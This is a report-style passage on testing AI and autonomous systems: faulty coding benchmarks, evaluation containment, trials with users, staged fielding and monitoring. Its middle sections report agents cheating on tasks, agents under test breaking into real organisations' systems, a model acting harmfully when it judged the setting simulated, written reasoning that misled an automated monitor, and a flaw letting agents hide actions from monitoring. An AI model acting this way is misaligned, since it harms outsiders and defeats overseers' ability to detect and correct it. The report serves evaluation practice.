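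METR adds that the wording of the instructions can affect how often a model cheats. A report on an agent should therefore include the instructions, the cheating rate and the score under each rule. METR judged from other benchmarks and the long-term trend that GPT-5.6 Sol was not far beyond other leading models.

The tasks may also be faulty. SWE-bench Verified, a widely used benchmark, has 500 problems from real software projects. In each, a model has to fix a fault, and hidden tests check the repair. In OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), engineers examined 138 problems that one of the company's models had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. They found serious flaws in 59.4 per cent of them. Some tests rejected working repairs because they required a function name that the instructions never mentioned.

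That comes to about 82 problems, or 16 per cent of the benchmark. If nobody could solve them honestly, the highest honest score would be about 84 per cent, and the best models had already reached 80.9 per cent. Progress on the benchmark had slowed, perhaps partly because the remaining problems were faulty. Other scores were too high because every model OpenAI probed could reproduce parts of some problems or their solutions from its training data.

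OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, then audited it too. In July, *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimated that about 30 per cent of the benchmark's 731 tasks were broken, and OpenAI withdrew its recommendation. A human-supervised automated review had identified 27.4 per cent as broken, and a separate review by engineers had identified 34.1 per cent. Both reviews examined only tasks that an initial filter had flagged, so they may have missed other broken tasks.

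The best score on SWE-Bench Pro had risen from 23.3 to 80.3 per cent in eight months. Roughly 30 per cent of the tasks were broken, so a model that failed all of them could have scored only about 70 per cent. The best model must therefore have passed about a third of the broken tasks. Some of the hidden tests accepted incomplete repairs. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* also reports that Artificial Analysis, which ranks AI models, had already dropped the benchmark because some models copied solutions from the projects' histories. Testers should check passes as well as failures.

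### Realism and containment

To see how the search-planning agent would work in service, testers need to connect it to weather services, radar and staff. Each connection also means that the agent's mistakes can affect real operations, for example by sending a lifeboat to the wrong place. Cutting the connections prevents this, but testers then learn less about how the agent copes with a slow server or a colleague who misunderstands a request.

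In 2026 several laboratories disclosed that agents under test had reached real systems outside the test environment. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reported unauthorised access to three organisations' systems. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) added a fourth incident in September, bringing the total to seven test runs. The models were told in their instructions that they had no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) attributes this to a misunderstanding between Anthropic and a testing partner.

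METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) examined a separate incident in which OpenAI's agents coordinated a multi-day attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Kumari's *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* also mentions a case involving Meta's model Muse Spark. METR also searched its own tests and said in August that an initial scan had found no evidence of agents attacking outsiders (METR, 2026).

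In July, the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested Mythos 5 with the internet connection deliberately left open and the usual safeguards switched off, so that it could measure the model's full ability. Infobae reports that in nine of 43 runs the model took unauthorised actions that affected real people or organisations. This setup made the test more realistic, but it also put people at risk who had never agreed to take part.

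The Anthropic and AISI incidents occurred in security exercises where models were told to break into something and ran without the safeguards that normally accompany a public release. They are poor evidence of how often an office assistant would do harm, but they do show that telling an agent it is offline does not isolate it. Testers need to check the connection themselves before each run and keep complete records. Anthropic missed some runs with internet access when it first searched about 141,000 records, so it found the fourth incident only later. It then searched about 481 million records and found no other case of similar severity.

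Anthropic believes that proper isolation would have prevented its incidents, but it holds the models partly responsible because they should behave acceptably even when isolation fails. Its pre-release tests had not indicated misbehaviour this severe. None of them had combined conflicting signs about whether the environment was real or simulated with a security exercise that could not be solved within its permitted scope.

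For many agents, testers can keep some realism by letting the agent read live data while simulating the effects of its actions. The search-planning agent could read live forecasts through a connection that blocks everything else, while its orders go to a simulated control room. This setup would not suit a security test, because even a request for information may be part of an attack.

### When a model recognises a test

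If a language model behaves differently when it classifies a situation as artificial, tests may give a poor estimate of how it usually behaves. A police officer in a marked car has a similar problem estimating how fast people usually drive, because drivers slow down when they see the car.

The latest measurements come from Anthropic's September assessment, for which Anthropic simulated one of its incidents and counted the runs in which a model took at least one severely harmful action, such as deceiving a person or breaking into an outsider's system. Mythos 5 did so in 82 per cent of runs, compared with 31 per cent for Opus 5 and 33 per cent for Mythos 5.1, both newer models. In every harmful run, the model had expressed the belief that the situation was fake in some way. Mythos 5 treated the whole environment as simulated in 76 per cent of its harmful runs. In the rest, it accepted that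 the computer systems were real but described the people as bots or actors.

The models were right that they were in a simulation, which makes the results hard to apply to real use. Suppose a model does harm in half of the runs in which it concludes that the setting is fake, and in no others. If it reaches that conclusion in 60 per cent of test runs, the test shows a harm rate of 30 per cent. With that same test result, the harm rate in service could be 1 per cent if the model mistakes 2 per cent of real settings for fake ones, or 10 per cent if it mistakes 20 per cent of them.

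A model that can recognise tests may also look safer than it is. If a model recognised nine tests in ten and always behaved well in them, but misbehaved in 5 per cent of all other runs, it would misbehave in 0.5 per cent of tests and 5 per cent of runs in service. METR saw GPT-5.6 Sol reason about its test environment, and was somewhat reassured that the model's misbehaviour was open enough to detect. METR might worry more about a later model that misbehaved much less, because that model could have learned to avoid detection.

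Testers can read a model's written reasoning for signs that it has recognised a test, but the reasoning may be misleading. In July, Anthropic reported that its models had attacked real targets because they believed the targets were simulated. By September it considered that claim too strong, because it had relied on what the models wrote. In replays of the most serious incident, stronger hints that the setting was real made Mythos 5 more likely to acknowledge possible harm but did not meaningfully change its actions. The model stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.

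The same reasoning misled an automated monitor, which flagged about 1 per cent of Mythos 5's actions in that incident when it could read the reasoning. When Anthropic removed the reasoning and left the instructions, actions and results, the monitor flagged about 50 per cent. Testers should therefore judge a model's actions separately from its explanations.

More realistic tests would help, but they are hard to build. Anthropic suspects that some of its simulations were recognizable as tests because a language model had written the messages attributed to people. Reusing real messages, with the senders' permission, might remove that clue.

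### What testers do now

The basic method is to run the same task many times and record every step, keeping the model version, settings, tools and starting memory the same. This can distinguish agents that have the same average success rate. An agent that succeeds 80 per cent of the time on each of ten tasks has the same average as one that always completes eight of them and always fails the other two. The coastguard might prefer the second agent, because it could assign people to the two tasks the agent always fails.

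Agents are easier to test repeatedly than boats, because testers can run many copies at once. By the trial-count formula, 299 runs without a failure support a claim that the failure rate is below 1 per cent. The runs in Anthropic's incidents took between 10 and 34 hours of active work, and 299 copies in parallel could finish runs of that length in under two days. But 299 runs of one task support a claim about that task alone. Resetting the memory each time makes the runs comparable but less realistic, since an agent in service keeps its memory. Testers could repeat some tasks with a month of accumulated memory to see how much difference it makes.

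Mock services are programs that stand in for outside systems, such as a weather service or control room. They let testers see whether the agent requests the right information, stays within its limits and recovers when a service fails. Testers can also record the replies from one run and replay them in another, which helps them trace a fault. But if an updated agent makes a new request, the recording contains no reply to it. Mock services can't show how real services and people would respond, and an unconvincing one may let the agent detect that it is being tested.

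Government-owned benchmarks would let buyers set tasks that vendors had not chosen or practised. In March 2026 the Pentagon sought an evaluation harness and methods of creating benchmarks for a project called Mystic Depot. According to ExecutiveGov, the benchmarks must cover unclassified, secret and top secret work, resist gaming, and use openly available models as a fair baseline. The harness must test agents as well as single answers. If it works, the Pentagon could compare vendors on its own tasks soon after each release, which matters because it has a 30-day target for adopting new models. Keeping the tasks secret would make it harder for developers to train on the answers, but fewer outsiders could find faulty tasks, so the Pentagon would need to pay for audits like OpenAI's.

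Outside evaluators can examine things that no benchmark measures, such as whether a laboratory's own monitoring works. CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* describes a trial at OpenAI from 21 July to 11 August 2026. The safety non-profits METR and Redwood Research each sent one researcher, who had access to internal code, documents and some technical staff. The researchers found several new vulnerabilities, including one that agents could have used to keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. A tester who could only send the model questions would have had little chance of finding it.

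Such access usually comes with limits on what evaluators can publish. OpenAI received a 61-page report on the trial, but the public got only a broad summary, from which the company could remove sensitive information. METR also needed OpenAI's approval to publish its June evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol. METR says OpenAI's review did not change its conclusions, but warns readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight. METR has an initial eight weeks to investigate Anthropic's incidents, with wide access to records and permission to hear confidential information from employees.

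OpenAI told the evaluators that it had since fixed every vulnerability that affected its production safeguards. METR and Redwood had not verified the fixes, so going back to check them would be a useful next test and take little effort.

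## Trials with users, staged fielding and monitoring in service

An operational trial, unlike a test of the software alone, shows whether typical users do their jobs better with a system. The army's vehicle detector is a good example.

### An operational trial, step by step

The testers recruit 24 analysts from ordinary units and give them only the training that every unit will get. During a normal four-hour shift, the analysts watch aerial video for 20 vehicles that an opposing team has hidden in woods and villages. They must report each one in time for a patrol to reach it. Radio calls interrupt them, as they would in service.

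Each analyst works one shift with the detector and one without it, on different footage. Half start with the detector, so that practice and tiredness affect both sets of results equally. The comparison is essential because finding 70 per cent of vehicles with the detector is an improvement only if analysts find fewer without it.

The testers write the scoring rules before the first shift. Trackers on the vehicles provide the truth. The scorers work for neither the developer nor the analysts' unit, and they mark each report without knowing whether the analyst had the detector. An invented set of results might look like this:

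| | Without the detector | With the detector |
|---|---|---|
| Vehicles reported in time | 288 of 480 (60%) | 336 of 480 (70%) |
| False reports | 48 | 120 |
| Share of reports that were correct | 86% | 74% |

The detector helps a commander who can send a patrol to every report. A commander with only 300 patrols would find about 257 vehicles from the unaided reports and 221 from the reports made with the detector, so the detector would make the mission less successful. Testing the model alone would not have revealed this, because the detector's effect on the mission depends on the number of patrols.

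The testers should compare each analyst's two shifts instead of treating the 480 vehicles as independent trials. A few very good or very bad analysts could otherwise account for most of the difference.

### Measuring over-trust and under-trust

Users over-trust a system when they accept output they should have rejected, and under-trust it when they reject output they should have accepted. A trial can measure both if the testers know which outputs were right. For example, if two teams each receive 400 alarms, of which 300 are correct, the testers can count how many of the 100 false alarms each team accepted and how many of the 300 correct ones it rejected.

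| | Team A | Team B |
|---|---|---|
| Correct alarms accepted | 290 of 300 | 225 of 300 |
| False alarms accepted | 10 of 100 | 75 of 100 |
| All alarms accepted | 75% | 75% |

Team A can tell correct alarms from false ones. Team B accepts three-quarters of both, so it trusts the detector too much when an alarm is false and too little when it is correct.

Some of the pictures that cause false alarms would mislead any analyst, even without a detector. To separate these errors from over-trust, testers can ask analysts for their own judgement before showing them the detector's answer. If an analyst judges 80 pictures correctly, then changes 32 of those answers to match a mistaken detector, the analyst has abandoned 40 per cent of those correct judgements because of the detector. Writing down an answer first probably makes people more careful than they would be on a busy shift, so testers should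 skip that step on some shifts.

Trust also changes with experience. An analyst who has seen 500 correct alarms in a row may stop checking, and a two-day trial would be too short to reveal this. Testers can plant extra errors in a long exercise, but if they plant too many, the analysts will become unusually suspicious.

Project Maven, the Pentagon programme that uses AI to find objects in drone and satellite images, has seen apparent cases of both too little trust and too much. *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare* (Kraus, 2026), a review of the journalist Katrina Manson's book on the programme, reports that special operators in Somalia found the early software useless and disconnected it. Their distrust was largely justified, because more than half of the software's detections were wrong, although it once spotted a person in the bushes whom every human screener had missed.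 Years later, an officer described approving the algorithm's conclusions in quick succession: "Accept. Accept. Accept." Judging whether this was over-trust would require knowing how many of those conclusions were right.

GZERO Media (2026) reports, citing Manson, that Maven's capacity rose from about 1,000 targets a day to 5,000 after engineers added language models, and that the ability to cross-check was eroding. Spending five minutes on each of 5,000 targets would take about 417 hours a day, the work of 52 people on eight-hour shifts.

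### Project Maven's accuracy

Maven's best-known accuracy figures come from the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps, and Bloomberg published them in 2024. Soldiers correctly identified a tank 84 per cent of the time, compared with about 60 per cent for Maven, whose accuracy fell to about 30 per cent in snow.

Kane and Chaudhry write in War on the Rocks that the 60 and 84 per cent figures are the most recent public test data, and that nobody outside the programme can tell whether the gap has since closed, widened or reversed.

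Other figures published since describe earlier models. *Point, click, destroy*, another review of Manson's book, reports that models with a 70 per cent success rate in Afghanistan dropped to 30 per cent in the Philippines, where people walked in front of green jungle instead of dusty yellow ground. Trajectory Magazine's *Operationalizing Project Maven* gives an accuracy of about 80 per cent one week into the first combat trials, which seems to conflict with most detections in Maven's first months being wrong. Both could be true if one figure measures how often the software labelled real objects correctly and the other includes false alarms.

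Maven could still be useful despite the gap between 84 and 60 per cent, because analysts work with it. Suppose 100 of 10,000 images show a tank, and an analyst can check 100 images an hour. Alone, the analyst finds 84 tanks in 100 hours. If the software flags 60 of the tanks and 2 per cent of the other images, the analyst checks only 258 images and finds about 50 tanks in under three hours. That suits a commander who needs results quickly but not one who has to find every tank. With false alarms on 20 per cent of the other images, checking the flagged images would take about 20 hours, so a buyer needs to know the false-alarm rate as well as the two accuracy figures.

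Leaders of the 18th Airborne Corps also judged progress by the efficiency of targeting rather than by software milestones. *Building the Tech Coalition*, a Georgetown University study (Probasco, 2024), reports that a targeting cell of about 20 people in the corps's exercises matched the performance of a cell from the 2003 Iraq war that had more than 2,000 staff. *Beyond Targeting* (Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, 2026) still cited the comparison in July 2026.

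This is good evidence that Maven saves labour, but it compares an exercise with a war about two decades earlier, and much else changed in between. Staff numbers also don't measure how many targets were correct. A stronger trial would give the same task to two present-day teams, one with Maven and one without, and have outsiders score the targets.

### What failed in the 2025 trials

Several autonomous boats and drones failed in US trials in 2025.

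| When | What happened |
|---|---|
| May | More than a dozen uncrewed boats stopped during a Navy exercise off California |
| Some weeks before the July collision | A boat under tow suddenly accelerated and capsized the support boat, throwing its captain into the water |
| July | One boat stalled off California, and another hit it and vaulted over its deck |
| August | An interceptor drone crashed in Oregon and started a 22-acre fire |
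| November | Two Altius drones crashed, one of them after falling 8,000 feet |

Reuters revealed the July collision that August. The two boats came from rival makers, Saronic and BlackSea, and BlackSea also built the boat under tow. A person with direct knowledge blamed both accidents on software failures and human error, including breakdowns in communication between the boats' onboard systems and external autonomy software. The Navy and both makers declined to comment.

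The Wall Street Journal's *‘We Do Fail … a Lot’* (2025) covers the May and August failures involving systems from the defence company Anduril. According to The Daily Upside's *Defense Darling Anduril Grapples with Military Tech Glitches*, the boats ran Anduril's Lattice software and stopped automatically because they had not followed their instructions. dev.ua reports that sailors warned of a possible threat to life. Reuters' *US defense firm Anduril faces setbacks from drone crashes* describes the November crashes.

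Anduril replied that finding faults is the purpose of testing. Its spokesperson told Reuters that test failures are "a natural – and intentional – part of that process" and that these failures were isolated examples among hundreds of tests. She also said the Altius had flown more than 2,000 hours in tests, demonstrations and deployments.

Anduril is right about the purpose of tests, and a programme with no test failures has probably avoided the hard conditions. But readers cannot work out a failure rate from a total number of tests or hours. They also need to know how many flights failed, with which software version and in what conditions.

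The harm a fault does also depends on when testers find it and who is nearby. Engineers can look for communication faults between two pieces of software on a rig ashore, where a sudden burst of throttle only spins a motor. *Inside the Pentagon's AI War Machine* (Bateman and Manson, 2026) discusses what appears to be the same towing accident. Manson says that the boat had switched into autonomous mode by accident, and that the organisers stopped testing and drew up safety procedures. A simple engine lock during towing might have protected the captain.

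The May and July failures also show a weakness in the common safeguard of stopping a boat when its software cannot interpret its situation: the stopped boat becomes an obstacle to the others. A trial with a single boat could not have revealed this.

After the July collision, the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit indefinitely paused a contract worth nearly $20 million with L3Harris, one of the software suppliers, according to Reuters. L3Harris said it stood behind its product.

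### Fielding in stages

Buyers can decide in advance what would lead them to pause, and expose few people to a new system until it has earned wider use. The coastguard might introduce its patrol boat like this:

| Stage | What happens | Condition for moving on | Condition for going back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Silent running | The detector runs on the harbour pilots' launch, and the crew steers without seeing its output | It finds 97% of small craft in 400 encounters, including 50 in fog | Each retrained version starts here |
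| Limited use | Two boats patrol on clear days with a safety crew aboard | They meet the 95% requirement in each of the four easiest combinations of conditions | A collision, or two emergency interventions in a week, returns the boats to silent running |
| Wider use | More boats patrol without a crew, adding night and then fog | The boats pass in each new combination before patrolling in it alone | A confirmed rise in failures returns the boats to limited use |

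Running a new system silently, without acting on its output, lets testers compare it with the old one on the same cases, as hospitals did with the two versions of Epic's sepsis model. Limited use adds evidence about how operators use the output and, for an autonomous boat, how other skippers react to it.

An operator can return to the old system only if that system still exists. If the coastguard sells its crewed vessels in the first month, it will be tempted to explain failures away. It should keep some of these vessels and their crews through the early stages, and name one person who can order the return to crewed operation without waiting for a committee.

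The 18th Airborne Corps developed its version of Maven through similar stages. Probasco describes a 90-day cycle of development, testing and feedback, with exercises that began with basic simulations and ended with units firing live rounds at practice targets. The stages limited the consequences of early mistakes, and developers could fix problems found in one exercise before the next.

The MASAI trial in Sweden put software for reading breast scans into limited use, with a written safety limit. Two radiologists normally read each scan there. The trial randomly assigned about 80,000 women either to that arrangement or to one in which software scored every scan and a second radiologist read only those with the highest scores. The organisers decided beforehand that the new arrangement would count as safe only if it found more than three cancers per 1,000 women.

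| | Two radiologists | With AI support |
|---|---|---|
| Women screened | 40,024 | 39,996 |
| Cancers found | 203 (5.1 per 1,000) | 244 (6.1 per 1,000) |
| Women called back for more tests | 817 | 861 |
| Scan readings by radiologists | 83,231 | 46,345 |

Screening with AI support easily met the trial's minimum for cancer detection, with 44 per cent fewer readings. That minimum was lenient, since a 40 per cent drop in detection would also have met it. Finding more cancers is also an incomplete measure of success, because some would never have caused harm. The trial's main measure was the number of cancers that appeared between screenings, which took two more years to collect. These cancers were no more common with AI support.

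### What to log, and how to find out the truth

A useful log lets someone else reconstruct a failure. For the patrol boat, it should contain the sensor data, the detector's output, the software version, the weather, and what the operator did and when. If storage is limited, the boat can keep full recordings of alarms, close passes and operator overrides, plus a random sample of everything else.

Reviewers need the random sample to find misses. Suppose the boat records 10,000 scenes and raises an alarm in 500. Reviewers check 100 alarms and find 90 correct, which suggests the detector found about 450 craft. They also check 100 of the 9,500 scenes without an alarm and find a craft in two, which suggests about 190 misses. The detector therefore found roughly 70 per cent of the craft. With only two misses in the sample, however, the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 40 to 95 per cent,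 so the reviewers should check many more of the scenes without an alarm.

Reviewers can also miss a kayak in fog, so they need a second source, such as harbour radar or a camera on the breakwater. In medicine, a later diagnosis may show whether the system was right. If that diagnosis comes two years later, it is too late for monitoring to protect current patients.

Users sometimes notice a problem before it shows up in any statistic. Probasco reports that soldiers saw Maven's algorithms perform worse as the weather changed, then worked with the developers to improve them. Giving users an easy way to report suspected problems takes little effort, but it works better for errors they can see.

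### How many cases reveal a rise in failures

Suppose the boat normally fails in 1 per cent of encounters, and the coastguard wants to notice if the rate doubles. The approximate number of labelled cases is

n = [1.645 × √(p₀(1 − p₀)) + 0.842 × √(p₁(1 − p₁))]² / (p₁ − p₀)²

where p₀ is the old rate and p₁ the new one. The figure 1.645 sets the chance of a false alarm at 5 per cent, and 0.842 sets the chance of noticing a real rise at 80 per cent. With rates of 1 and 2 per cent, n is 793, or about 800.

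The coastguard could investigate if it counts 13 or more failures in a batch of 800 encounters. A boat that still fails 1 per cent of the time would reach that number in about 6 per cent of batches, and a boat that fails 2 per cent of the time would reach it in about 81 per cent. At 20 encounters per patrol, a batch takes 40 patrols if somebody labels every encounter.

Counting failures separately for each condition can reveal a fault much sooner. Suppose fog accounts for 5 per cent of encounters, and a new fault raises the failure rate in fog from 1 to 21 per cent. The overall rate rises only to 2 per cent. But if the coastguard counts foggy encounters separately and investigates after two failures in 14, it has an 83 per cent chance of noticing the fault. Collecting 14 foggy encounters takes about 14 patrols.

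More counts also produce more false alarms. Even one count, repeated over 12 batches of 800, has a 54 per cent chance of raising at least one false alarm even if the boat has not changed. Operators should therefore investigate an alarm before withdrawing the fleet from service, unless the failures are dangerous.

The coastguard can also monitor the boat's inputs, which does not require labels. A sudden increase in dark or blurred pictures may mean that the season has changed or the lens is dirty. Monitoring inputs gives early warning of distribution shift, but it does not show whether the boat is failing more often.

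### When to retest

A rule that requires retesting only after software updates would miss several important changes.

| Change | What to test again |
|---|---|
| Retrained detector | Recordings from every condition, then live encounters in old and new conditions |
| New camera | Detection with pictures from that camera, and the delay before the boat reacts |
| Second harbour | Silent running there, even if the software is the same |
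| More boats for each operator | A trial with operators, to see whether they still notice problems |
| A confirmed rise in failures | The conditions in which it occurred, once engineers have found the cause |

*Test and Evaluation of DAF AI-Enabled Systems* (2023), a chapter of the National Academies' Air Force study, predicts that some units will retrain and retest models in the field, because connections to a central site may fail in a crisis. Units could then adapt quickly, but they would create many more versions to check. Five bases each retraining a model once a month would produce 60 versions a year, and checking each version on just 100 labelled cases would require 6,000 labels.

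Developers can reduce retesting by changing only part of a system. In 2023, the team behind the AI pilots for the XQ-58A Valkyrie, an uncrewed US jet, reportedly retrained the perception software between flights while keeping most behaviours fixed. The Air Force Research Laboratory's *AFRL artificial intelligence agents successfully pilot XQ-58A Valkyrie uncrewed jet aircraft* (2023) describes the first flight of its machine-learning algorithms on the aircraft, which took place on 25 July and lasted three hours.

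Keeping the behaviours fixed makes faults easier to trace. If the aircraft turns too late after an update that changed only the perception model, engineers can start by looking there. But fixed behaviours can still produce different actions when their inputs change. A new perception model might detect other aircraft earlier but misplace them by 30 metres instead of 10. Turns that were safe with the smaller error might no longer be safe, even though the turning software is the same. Testers therefore still need to fly the complete system, though they can concentrate on situations where the old and new perception models disagree.

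### When use can stand in for testing

Ukraine is the best example for supporters of fast fielding, who treat use as a source of evidence. Manson told Bateman that in early 2022 the Americans' algorithms were not adapted to snow or tanks, so the targeting team gathered more data and had companies retrain the algorithms overnight. Testers could not easily have collected that data before the invasion.

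When failures are mild, visible and reversible, monitoring a system in service can replace much of the testing before it is fielded. If the patrol boat's new route planner wastes fuel, the operator sees it on the first day, loses a little money and restores the old version. A long trial might cost more than the mistakes it prevented. The same is true of a tool that sorts an analyst's files, as long as the analyst can still find everything.

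Field evidence of rare, severe failures arrives too late to prevent harm. If the boat collides in one encounter in 10,000 and an update doubles that rate, the formula above gives about 80,000 encounters before the coastguard has a good chance of noticing. By the time it restored the old version, the boats would have hit about 16 craft and injured people.

Hidden failures, such as an undetected kayak that leaves no trace in the log, are worse in one respect, because they may go unnoticed even in a very large fleet. Military targeting errors can be both severe and hidden, because a strike is irreversible and the people who ordered it may never learn that the target was wrong. The Ukrainian example is therefore a much stronger argument for collecting data in war than for acting on an untested model's output.

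Consent also matters. A volunteer skipper in a sea trial knows about the experiment and can refuse to take part, but a family in a hired dinghy has no such choice. The coastguard should not include them in a trial unless it already has good evidence that the risk to them is very low.

The coastguard can monitor milder, more frequent events for early signs of severe failures, as with driverless cars. If harmless close passes occur in 1 per cent of encounters, it could notice a doubling in their rate after about 800 encounters instead of 80,000. This works only if the faults that cause collisions also cause close passes. A detector that misses a kayak entirely may give no such warning, so the coastguard needs to test for that fault before the boat operates near the public.
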